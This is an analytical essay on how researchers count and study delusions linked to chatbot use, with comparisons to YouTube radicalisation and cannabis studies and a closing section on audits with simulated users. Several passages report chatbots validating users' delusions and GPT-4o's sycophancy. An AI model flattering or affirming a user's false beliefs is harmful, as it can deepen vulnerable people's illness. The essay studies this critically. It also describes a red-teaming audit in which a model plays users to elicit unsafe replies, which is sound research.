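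According to Psychiatric News, Vanderbilt clinicians decided to search the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital that starts counting because it has noticed a cluster will tend to find more cases than one chosen at random, so its rate may not apply elsewhere. Yet Vanderbilt's count also looks incomplete. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions a psychologist at the centre who reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number the search found in the whole institution over 40 months. Perhaps colleagues referred such patients to this psychologist, but it is also likely that other clinicians were not asking about AI use, or not recording the answers.

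Keyword searches also miss cases. ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes of only 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients. The Danish team searched for no other product by name, so it would have missed anyone whose doctor wrote only "Gemini" or "an AI companion".

The raters could have erred in either direction. At Vanderbilt, they agreed on 86% of their initial classifications and 83% of their judgements about the chatbot's role, and a colleague decided the rest. But they were reading notes by clinicians who had already decided that the chatbot was worth mentioning, and two raters can easily agree because both accept the clinician's opinion.

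### Did cases rise with GPT-4o?

Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of their 28 cases were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that later became notorious for sycophancy, in May 2024. They add that their design cannot establish causation. Whether 24 out of 28, or 86%, is strong evidence against the model depends on how many of the cases would be expected after that date even if the model had no effect.

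The study covered about 40 months, and 23 of them (57%) came after the release. If the 28 cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen after it. There were 24, and chance alone would produce that many or more only about once in 800 times, so something other than chance probably explains the excess.

The most obvious change is that many more people were using chatbots. Let *g* be the average number of users per month after the release, divided by the average before it. If the risk to each user stayed the same, the share of cases we should expect after the release is:

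0.57*g* / (0.57*g* + 0.43)

If use among Vanderbilt's patients was 4.5 times as high in the later period (*g* = 4.5), this comes to 86%, or 24 of 28 cases. In that case, GPT-4o may have been no more dangerous than earlier models.

Growth of that size is believable. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey from early 2024 in which 5% of US students had sought mental health support from a chatbot, and other surveys in which 24% to 47% of adults had done so. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend. Growth in use also need not account for the whole increase, because a tripling of use would produce the same factor of 4.5 if clinicians also became one and a half times as likely to record it.

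Comparing the groups within the study would be more informative. Growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' awareness should also have made the 17 ordinary mentions more common in the later months. If those mentions were spread evenly across the 40 months while the harmful cases were concentrated after May 2024, growth would be a much weaker explanation. The comparison would be imprecise with only 17 patients, and a patient seen after May 2024 was not necessarily using GPT-4o.

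### Reports that people volunteer

Hospital records cover only people who reach a hospital. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied reports submitted through a web form. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or a relative, ran the form from August 2025 to February 2026 and removed names before passing the responses to researchers at King's College London. Of 237 responses, 185 were detailed enough to use, 95 of them written by affected people and 90 by relatives, partners and friends. Raters found delusions in 102 of these reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

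Nobody knows how many people could have filled in the form, so these reports have no denominator. The people who did fill it in had already concluded that a chatbot was to blame and had found a group that agreed. Someone who became psychotic while using ChatGPT but blamed the government would not have written in, nor would someone a chatbot had persuaded to see a doctor. We therefore can't use the 50 validated cases to work out how often chatbots validate delusions. Morrin and colleagues describe the work as "preliminary signal detection", which is similar to the way drug regulators collect reports of side effects to decide what to investigate.

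Press coverage probably affected the timing as well. Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. That fits OpenAI's admission in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. But national newspapers and magazines began to cover such cases in May, and the form opened in August. People who wrote in after reading the coverage would mostly have described something recent, whichever model caused the harm.

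The reports also show how hard it is to recognise a delusion from a short written account. The usual measure of agreement between raters is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce. It is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For the presence of delusions, the two raters agreed on 70.8% of reports. The published kappa of 0.52 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39%:

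kappa = (0.708 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.52

The first two raters achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A third rater settled the disputes, which produced a total of 102 but did not make the accounts any clearer. Someone who writes that ChatGPT "woke up" may have a delusion, hold an unusual opinion or be using a metaphor, and a paragraph on a web form seldom shows how firmly they believe it.

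Agreement was worse, with a kappa of 0.35, on whether the person had developed a new mental illness, the judgement most relevant to whether chatbots make healthy people ill. The form for relatives and friends made this harder to judge because it didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of the first-hand reports but only 9% of the second-hand ones. Taken at face value, the second-hand figure would suggest that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

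A survey can provide a denominator, which a web form lacks. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog about psychosis among their friends and family, and received 4,156 responses. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis* he estimated that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people develop AI psychosis each year, depending on how strictly he defined it. Among a billion people, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 cases a year, compared with the 250,000 new psychotic disorders we would expect anyway. Asking about friends and family lets a few thousand respondents report on many more people. However, respondents may not know which of those people have been psychotic, and they have to guess what part the chatbot played. The blog's readers may also know an unusual number of heavy AI users.

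### What 0.07% of users means

The largest published count comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this meant 560,000 people, the figure given in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The number spread quickly, often as a count of the people ChatGPT was making psychotic or manic.

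OpenAI's 0.07% is not directly comparable with the incidence of psychosis. Incidence counts only new cases, while OpenAI's figure includes anyone who showed possible signs that week, even if they had been ill for 20 years. It also includes mania, which often occurs without psychosis. These differences matter because an incidence of 25 per 100,000 a year is about 0.5 per 100,000 a week, whereas OpenAI flagged 70 per 100,000, more than 100 times as many. Au Yeung and colleagues add that nobody can tell from the figure how many of these users had AI-associated delusions and how many had psychosis of another kind.

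We need to compare the 0.07% with the share of users who would show such signs in an ordinary week if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Nobody has measured that share. Suppose that four in every 1,000 users, or 3.2 million people, have a psychotic disorder. If one in six of them wrote something that revealed it in a given week, OpenAI would flag about 530,000 users, close to the published number, even if ChatGPT had harmed none of them. If only one in 20 did, OpenAI would flag 160,000, and the other 400,000 or so would need another explanation. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the 0.07% is compatible with anything from no excess illness to a great deal of it.

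The software that flags conversations also makes mistakes. OpenAI warns in a footnote that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 users in every 100,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania. The software detects 90% of them, and wrongly flags just one in 2,000 of everyone else, such as a novelist drafting a paranoid character or a woman describing her brother's breakdown. Then:

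flagged = (0.9 × 20) + (99,980 / 2,000) ≈ 18 + 50 = 68 per 100,000

This is almost exactly 0.07%, but only about a quarter of the flagged users are real cases. The software could also be missing many people who hide their beliefs or express them calmly. To correct the figure, outsiders would need to know how often it makes each kind of error.

OpenAI calls the estimate an initial analysis that may change materially, and says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. So a later fall in the percentage would not necessarily mean that fewer users were ill. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. In the subtitle of its post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's undesirable responses had fallen by 65% to 80%. That would be an improvement in what the model writes,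 but it would not show how many users become ill.

Similar percentages from different studies can also give a false impression of agreement. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But their figure is a share of mental health patients over 40 months, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. The Danish figure of 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07%, but it includes eating disorders. None of these figures supports the others, because there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

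### What a sound count needs

A better count would begin by asking every patient the same questions, whatever their diagnosis and whether or not they mention AI. The questions could follow *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, which covers what patients use AI for and why, their attachment to it, their sense of reality, any risks, and the effect on their daily life. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests also asking which models they use and how often. Asking everyone is feasible, since *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* describes a German university clinic that collected data on chatbot use from consecutive patients over six months.

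Researchers also have to define a case before they start, and the definition should not mention AI. They could count every first psychotic episode in a defined area that meets standard diagnostic criteria, and record the date of the earliest symptom. The total would then not grow merely because doctors had read about AI psychosis. A definition such as "chatbot use that worsened psychosis" requires raters to decide what caused the worsening before they can count a case.

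Blinding the raters would keep their opinions about chatbots from affecting the result. One rater would judge each person's diagnosis and date of onset from notes with every reference to AI removed. Another would classify each person's chatbot use without knowing who had become psychotic.

Finally, the patients need a comparison group who answer the same questions, for example people of the same age and sex from the same area who have not become psychotic. Suppose that 75% of first-episode patients had used a chatbot every week in the year before their earliest symptoms. If 75% of the comparison group had too, the first figure would be unremarkable. If only 60% had, the odds of weekly use would be twice as high among the patients:

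(0.75 / 0.25) / (0.60 / 0.40) = 3 / 1.5 = 2

A study in a region the size of the Danish one, with about 350 new cases a year and an equal number of people for comparison, could distinguish the difference between those two percentages from chance within a year. It would still need to check for patients who never reached the service. Only 16% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed had done this.

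## Separating who arrives from what happens to them

Suppose a reliable count finds that heavy chatbot users become psychotic three times as often as other people. That could still reflect a selection effect, in which researchers mistake a difference that existed before people started using chatbots for a result of using them. Scholars of online radicalisation made progress on the same problem with YouTube once they could see what individuals had watched.

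### What viewing records showed about YouTube

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues analysed the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. The records came from a representative panel tracked by Nielsen, a market research company. The team labelled 974 political channels and found that only about 0.05% of users mainly watched the far-right ones.

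The records fitted poorly with the idea that recommendations were leading people to the far right. If they were, the team reasoned, viewers should mostly reach far-right videos from other videos, watch more of them as a session went on, and show more interest in far-right material on YouTube than elsewhere. Another YouTube video came immediately before 36% of far-right views, while 41% came from outside YouTube. In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were no more common at the end than at the start. People who mainly watched far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere on the web.

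Many viewers probably had an interest in far-right videos before they came to YouTube, but these tests don't rule out an effect. The YouTube home page, which also displays recommendations, accounts for another 8% of far-right views. The session test could detect someone who moved from cookery videos to white nationalist ones in one evening, but not someone who did so over a year. And people who visit far-right websites may have first developed that interest on YouTube.

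Hosseinmardi and colleagues also followed people over time. They matched viewers who had watched at least four far-right videos in one session with viewers of similar browsing habits, background and politics who had never watched more than one. After the binge, the first group's far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds a day relative to the second group's. The team warns against treating this as an effect of the binge, because someone who has just become interested in the far right will both binge and keep watching. A study that compared chatbot users before and after their first all-night conversation would have the same weakness.

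It would help to know what people were like before they watched YouTube videos. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension. From July to December 2020, the extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. A survey from late 2018 had already measured racial resentment and hostile sexism in 851 of them.

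Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. Participants' answers in 2018 predicted who would watch. The team's model estimates that a person with the lowest possible sexism score would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and a person with the highest would watch 51 minutes. Only 3% of participants ever followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel when they didn't already subscribe to a similar one.

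Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the 2020 audience was already resentful in 2018, but much less evidence about how it became resentful. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, and the older system may have raised some people's resentment before the 2018 survey. Chatbot researchers who recruit people today have the same difficulty, since chatbots may already have affected those people. The people whom chatbots harmed most may also have stopped using them, which would make the remaining users look unusually resilient.

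Chen and colleagues disagree with readers who took these studies to clear YouTube of blame, because a platform that only serves an existing audience still hosts the videos, recommends more of them to subscribers, and helps their makers earn money from advertising and donations. Small percentages can also mean many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on YouTube in an average month. Similarly, if a user comes to a chatbot with a delusion and leaves more convinced of it, selection would explain why he came but not why his conviction grew.

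### What a single survey of chatbot users can show

In July 2025 Benjamin Buck and Anne Julia Maheux, of the University of North Carolina, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 about chatbots and early signs of psychosis. They report the results in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. The survey included a 21-question form about unusual experiences and the distress they cause. Of the 952 people who gave usable answers, 267 scored above a cutoff for elevated risk, which is a reason for a proper assessment but not a diagnosis.

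People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but this is not very informative because 89% of the sample had tried one. Among users, 22% of those at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others (an odds ratio of 2.56). Users at elevated risk were also more likely to start six or more conversations a day, but their sessions were not clearly longer. Of these users, 46% thought of a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22% of the others.

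They also reported more delusion-like experiences with AI. For example, 17% of them agreed that AI gave them facts about how people were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the others. Some of this difference is circular, because people who score high on a suspicion questionnaire will tend to agree with suspicious statements about AI.

Buck and Maheux say that their survey cannot show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, because everyone answered all the questions on one occasion. A young woman who is both suspicious and a heavy user may have been suspicious at school and discovered ChatGPT later, or she may have become suspicious during months of long conversations with it. Or she may have lost her job and her sleep, and then become both suspicious and a heavy user. All three histories would produce the same answers, and no statistical adjustment can recover the missing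 dates. Asking her when each thing began would help a little, but people remember gradual changes badly, and someone who blames the chatbot may wrongly remember her symptoms as starting after she began using it.

### How selection alone can triple the rate

Imagine a million people, of whom 20,000 (2%) are prone to psychosis. Each year, 1% of the prone people and 0.005% of the others become psychotic. Chatbots have no effect on either group, but 30% of the prone people use them heavily, compared with 10% of the others.

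| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People prone to psychosis | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Other people | 98,000 | 882,000 |
| New cases among prone people | 60 | 140 |
| New cases among other people | 5 | 44 |
| New cases per 100,000 people | 62 | 21 |

In this hypothetical case, heavy users develop psychosis three times as often as everyone else, even though chatbots have harmed nobody. The whole difference arises because people prone to psychosis make up 5.8% of heavy users and only 1.6% of everyone else. Nothing else in the figures would look odd, since overall incidence is 25 per 100,000, close to the base rate, and 94% of heavy users are not prone to psychosis.

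The assumption about heavy use is reasonable. If we replace 30% and 10% with the 22% and 10% that Buck and Maheux found, selection alone still roughly doubles the rate. But their elevated-risk group is much broader than the 2% in the example, and some of its heavy use could have contributed to the symptoms.

Comparing prone people only with other prone people removes the selection effect in the example, because 1% of them fall ill whether or not they use chatbots heavily. But researchers first have to identify who is prone. Suppose a questionnaire identifies four in five prone people and never wrongly flags anyone else. The people it clears still include 4,000 who are prone, and within this cleared group heavy users fall ill about twice as often as the rest (17 per 100,000 against 8). A researcher could truthfully report that the risk doubled "after adjusting for vulnerability", even though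 the difference came from selection.

No real questionnaire is that accurate. Conversation logs may not help much either. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 766 people who had also completed a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms used ChatGPT more for emotional support, loneliness and personal problems, and they used it a lot late at night. But a model predicting from language alone who had these symptoms scored 0.591, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If psychosis is similarly hard to predict, an AI company could not adjust for vulnerability just from what users write.

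### Measuring people before they become heavy users

In a cohort study, researchers record people's mental health at the start, then follow them to see who starts using chatbots heavily and who becomes ill. This avoids relying on people's memory of their earlier mental health and shows whether heavy users already differed from others. Several cohorts of chatbot users reported results in 2026, but their main outcomes were loneliness, well-being or problematic use, not psychosis.

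Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over a year. People who felt more isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who used them more later felt more isolated. These results relied on a single question to measure isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not clearly predict feeling less connected. The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people seek out chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution about both findings because their analyses were exploratory.

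Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI and, a year later, whether they found their use hard to control. People with stronger motives of any kind (escape, company, entertainment or getting things done) later reported more problematic use. But Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem from the start. The measures also overlap, since turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety counts as a sign of problematic use and resembles the escape motive.

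Cohorts also lose people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, but only 439 answered again about a year later. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys in Folk and Dunn's study, and 979 answered them all. People who become psychotic are presumably less likely to fill in the next questionnaire, so the missing people may include most of the cases. Linking a cohort to hospital records would solve much of this problem, because the hospital would record the diagnosis even if the person stopped answering surveys.

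Getting a large enough cohort is a harder problem. At the usual rate, two or three people in a cohort of 10,000 adults would develop a psychotic disorder in a year. Researchers who want enough cases are tempted to study milder changes measured by questionnaire, which also has problems. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) asked 1,100 Americans in August 2021, and again a year later, how willing they were to support illegal or violent political action. They classified 158 people as having become more extreme, but only 52 of them had enough YouTube history to analyse.

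The videos those 52 people watched contained 13% more language of grievance than the videos watched by people whose views had stayed stable. The videos may have changed them, or people who were already aggrieved may have chosen those videos. Over the year, the grievance and anger in their videos fell, whereas a simple account of growing exposure would predict a rise.

The label is also doubtful. Chandio and Nithyanand gave it to anyone whose change was more than one standard deviation above average. That rule picks out about 16% of people whenever scores follow a bell curve. Each participant answered about two issues and the researchers used the larger change, so the average would have risen even if answers had varied at random. A chatbot study that defined harm as an unusually large rise in suspicion would have the same flaw.

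### Comparing people with themselves

Differences between people matter less if researchers compare each person with themselves at another time. A man's genes, childhood and lifelong tendency to suspicion are the same in March as in September, so they can't explain why he fell ill in September rather than in March.

Suppose researchers study 100 patients and compare the week before each patient's first delusion with a week six months earlier. Thirty patients used a chatbot heavily only in the later week, and ten only in the earlier one. The other 60 had the same level of use in both weeks, so they don't affect the comparison. The odds of a first delusion then appear three times as high (30 / 10) after a week of heavy use as after a week without it.

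Part of that estimate could reflect the spread of chatbots. Researchers can check this by comparing the same two weeks in similar people who stayed well. If 15 of them used chatbots heavily only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one, growth in chatbot use accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the estimate falls from 3 to 2 (3 / 1.5).

Comparing the same person in two different weeks cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of anything else that changed between them. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. But the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the chatbots when they were lonely, grieving or going through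 a breakup. If a man installs Replika the week his marriage ends, his posts will probably become sadder over the next months with or without it, and comparing him with his earlier self would wrongly attribute the effects of the divorce to the app. Comparison users would correct for this only if their marriages had ended too.

Within-person designs also suit sudden effects better than gradual ones. If a year of daily use slowly impaired a woman's judgement, she would be a heavy user in both of the weeks being compared and would contribute nothing to the comparison. Researchers must exclude the weeks after onset, since a patient in hospital may have no phone, and the resulting drop in use would be an effect of the illness.

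### When the illness begins before the use

All these designs can fail because of the prodrome, the period of early symptoms before psychosis. Imagine 100 people who will develop psychosis whatever they do. Their first odd ideas appear in January. In February they join a cohort study, and none of them has a diagnosis or uses a chatbot heavily. In March, 40 of them start asking a chatbot about their ideas for hours a day, and in June doctors diagnose all 100. For those 40, the study will correctly show no diagnosis, then heavy use, then psychosis, even though chatbots caused none of the illnesses.

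Chatbot use will often precede psychotic illness just by coincidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the prodrome (early phase) of schizophrenia and related illnesses usually falls in adolescence and early adulthood, the ages at which people use generative AI most. At a minimum, researchers need to compare people of the same age.

Researchers can also exclude any diagnosis made within, say, two years of the start of heavy use, because those patients may already have had early symptoms when they started. But chatbots may cause harm quickly. If some people lose touch with reality after three weeks of intense conversation, as several reports describe, this rule would exclude the cases in dispute.

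Researchers can also compare only people who have the same early symptoms. Whether this works depends on when they measure the symptoms. Suppose that after six months, 200 of 1,000 heavy users and 100 of 1,000 light users have early symptoms. If one in ten people with symptoms later becomes psychotic, and nobody else does, there will be 20 cases among the heavy users and 10 among the light users.

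If the two groups were alike at the start and the chatbot caused symptoms in the 100 extra people, it has doubled the risk of psychosis. But a researcher who compares people with the same symptoms at six months will find that one in ten becomes psychotic in both groups, and will wrongly conclude that heavy use is harmless, because adjusting for symptoms excludes the harm the chatbot did by causing them. If the 100 extra people already had symptoms and these led them to the chatbot, the adjustment is right, and a researcher who left it out would wrongly attribute their illness to the chatbot. A survey at six months gives the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires a measurement from before the heavy use.

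Zhang and colleagues found no clear direct link between early chatbot use and later well-being after they adjusted for well-being at the start and chatbot use a year later. This doesn't rule out harm, because continued use, which they adjusted for, is one of the ways early use could do harm. They did find a small indirect link, in which people who used chatbots more at the start kept using them more and had lower well-being. They attribute most of this link to less time spent with other people. But later use, time with people and later well-being were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and talk to a chatbot instead.

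Symptoms probably lead people to use chatbots, which then probably worsens their symptoms. Researchers can account for this if they record both use and symptoms every month. Statistical methods then give extra weight to people whose use is unusual given their symptoms so far, such as a man who is very suspicious of others but rarely opens a chatbot. After the weighting, heavy and light users have similar earlier symptoms, so researchers can compare them without adjusting away symptoms that appeared after the use. The method fails if the monthly questions miss whatever leads people to use the chatbot.

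### Imitating a trial and looking for hidden selection

Parikh and colleagues recommend target trial emulation, among other designs. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, which patterns of use they would compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. They then search existing records for people whose histories fit that trial.

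Emulating a trial prevents some large mistakes. Suppose researchers define a heavy user as anyone who spent 500 hours with a chatbot in 2026. A man who goes into hospital in mid-February, after 80 hours, counts as a light user, although at that pace he would have passed 500 hours by autumn. Heavy use then looks safe because people had to stay well to qualify as heavy users. In an emulated trial, researchers would classify him by the pattern of use he began in January and count whatever happened to him afterwards.

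Target trial emulation, however, can't randomly assign people to heavy chatbot use. Random assignment would make people already at risk about equally common in both groups, but the people in the records chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot. The choice of records also matters because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, most knowledge about AI use comes from company data, which leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. They compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

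To check for remaining selection, researchers can use a negative control, a comparison in which chatbots can't have had an effect. They might check whether today's heavy users had more psychiatric admissions in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. If heavy users were three times as likely to have been admitted then, selection could explain much of a threefold difference now. But this control detects only lasting vulnerability. Someone whose early symptoms began in 2026 may have been well in 2019, so finding no difference in 2019 would not rule out reverse causation.

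Researchers could also use another activity as the control, such as watching films late at night. If heavy film-watchers became psychotic as often as heavy chatbot users, chatbots would seem less likely to pose a distinctive risk. But films can also keep people awake, and if lost sleep contributes to psychosis, watching films would raise the risk too, making chatbots look safer than they are.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. A common version is the E-value, calculated from the risk ratio (RR):

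E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 3 + √6 ≈ 5.4

A hidden factor could fully explain a threefold difference if it were 5.4 times as common among heavy users and also made psychosis 5.4 times as likely. If one of these links is weaker, the other must be stronger. This threshold, called the E-value, would be demanding in many fields, but proneness explained the whole difference in the imaginary million people. It was only 3.7 times as common among heavy users, but it made psychosis 200 times as likely. Early symptoms probably predict psychosis very strongly too, so researchers studying chatbots should not be reassured by an E-value that would be high enough in heart disease research.

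### The long dispute over cannabis

People with psychosis use cannabis more than other people do, and psychiatrists have argued about the reason since the 1980s. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, a 2006 review, sets out three competing explanations: cannabis may bring on schizophrenia in vulnerable people, people may use it to relieve symptoms they already have (self-medication), or some other factor may increase both cannabis use and the risk of schizophrenia. Chatbot use and psychological harm could be linked in the same three ways.

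Much of the early evidence on cannabis and schizophrenia came from a study of 50,465 Swedish conscripts. Over 15 years, those who had used cannabis more often by the age of 18 were more likely to develop schizophrenia. This does not exclude self-medication, since men with more symptoms could have used more cannabis to relieve them. Counting which came first does not exclude it either. *Gone to Pot* cites a study in which cannabis use began at least a year before schizophrenia in 69% of cases and after it in 11%, but the early symptoms that precede schizophrenia sometimes last longer than a year.

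A later analysis of the conscripts was more convincing. *Are cannabis-using and non-using patients different groups?* reports that cannabis users still had higher rates of psychosis more than five years after researchers recorded their use, by which time most men already in the prodrome at conscription would have fallen ill. Nobody can yet repeat this analysis for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Once five years have passed, the analysis will describe people who began with models that OpenAI replaced long ago.

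Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had an even better safeguard, because they had asked children about psychotic symptoms at age 11, before most of them could have tried cannabis. *Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* reports that those who used cannabis at 15 had 4.5 times the odds of a schizophrenia-like illness at 26. When the researchers excluded everyone who had reported symptoms at 11, the figure fell to 3.12, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 13.29. The drop suggests that early symptoms explained part of the link, but the interval runs from a modest protective effect to a thirteenfold increase in the odds, so the remaining data supported few firm conclusions.

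*The Behavioral Sequelae of Cannabis Use in Healthy People* describes later, larger cohorts. In one of 6,534 people, cannabis use at 15 or 16 predicted a diagnosis of psychosis by 30, even after adjustment for early symptoms, other drugs and psychosis in a parent. In another, the link ran both ways, with psychotic symptoms at 13 predicting cannabis use at 16, and cannabis use at 16 predicting symptoms at 19. In Christchurch, however, people with psychotic symptoms went on to use less cannabis, the opposite of what we would expect if they were self-medicating.

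Critics of the self-medication explanation also had evidence from patients. *Minimizing policy-biased appraisals of the evidence on cannabis and psychosis* notes that people with psychosis give the same reasons for using cannabis as everyone else, such as enjoying it and fitting in with friends. Patients who keep using cannabis after treatment also relapse more often than those who stop, but this is weaker evidence because the patients who can't stop may be the most ill. Relapses among patients who go back to a chatbot would be weaker evidence for the same reason.

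Researchers have tried to separate selection from causation with genetic studies, since a person's genes are fixed before they use cannabis or develop psychosis. Some found that genetic variants linked to schizophrenia also make people more likely to try cannabis, which supports the idea that the drug attracts people already at risk. But *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use* found no such tendency in a large European study of patients and healthy people, and the link between cannabis and psychosis remained after adjusting for genetic risk. In 2024, *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* still called the question a "chicken or egg" problem.

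Most of the evidence now suggests that cannabis has some causal effect on psychosis. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?*, a 2025 review, combined ten studies, found that users had 2.88 times the odds of schizophrenia or psychosis-like experiences, and concluded that cannabis very likely contributes. The case rests on studies that mostly agree despite having different weaknesses, and some of them took decades. A child who was 11 when ChatGPT came out will not be 26 until 2037. But researchers who asked a cohort of children about psychotic symptoms before November 2022 already have a baseline that no new study can obtain, and they could start asking the same people about chatbots now.

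## Auditing chatbots with simulated users

In an audit, researchers pose as users and record what a chatbot does. Audits are quicker than cohort studies, which take years. They also avoid the selection effect that arises when people choose their own chatbots, because the researchers invent the users and assign them to chatbots. If two chatbots consistently reply differently to the same simulated user, the difference comes from the chatbots. But an audit can't show whether those replies make people ill, because its users are simulated.

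### The steps of an audit

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They first built 30 user profiles by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan, or reassurance. One profile, for example, was a person with psychosis who wants the chatbot to confirm a belief.

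They then ran the conversations. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each user, with instructions to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe reply. A conversation ended when this model judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the team ran every combination three times:

30 profiles × 9 chatbots × 3 runs = 810 conversations

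The team had another model grade each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as validating a false belief or encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder received the least concerning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

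The team also simulated mentally healthy users who wanted the same six things, and they received significantly less concerning replies. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell whether chatbots respond worse to vulnerable people or equally badly to everyone. Risk was highest where ordinary supportiveness reinforced the user's particular vulnerability. For example, sympathy that would comfort a grieving man may strengthen a paranoid man's suspicions.

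Concerning behaviour also increased as conversations went on, most steeply for psychosis and mania. The simulated user may have been pushing harder with every message, so this doesn't show that a long conversation weakens a chatbot's safeguards. To separate these explanations, researchers need to keep the user's message the same and change only what came before it.

### How auditors of YouTube separated the system from the user

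Auditors of YouTube took several years to solve a similar problem. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and used them to map links between channels. They then simulated a viewer who follows links at random. A viewer who started from the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators who oppose political correctness, could easily reach the more extreme "alt-lite", but could reach openly white nationalist channels only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

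These recommendations were not personalised, and real viewers don't click at random, so the map showed which channels viewers could reach through recommendations, but not whether YouTube led anyone to them. The same paper found that people who commented on milder channels often went on to comment on extreme ones, but it couldn't establish that recommendations were the reason.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) added personalisation in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Their 100,000 automated accounts first watched videos with a particular political slant, then followed recommendations. YouTube recommended videos that suited each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts this tendency grew as they followed more recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme. A growing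 share came from channels the team classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, but that share never exceeded 2.5%. The audit still could not show what a real person with the same history would have chosen to watch.

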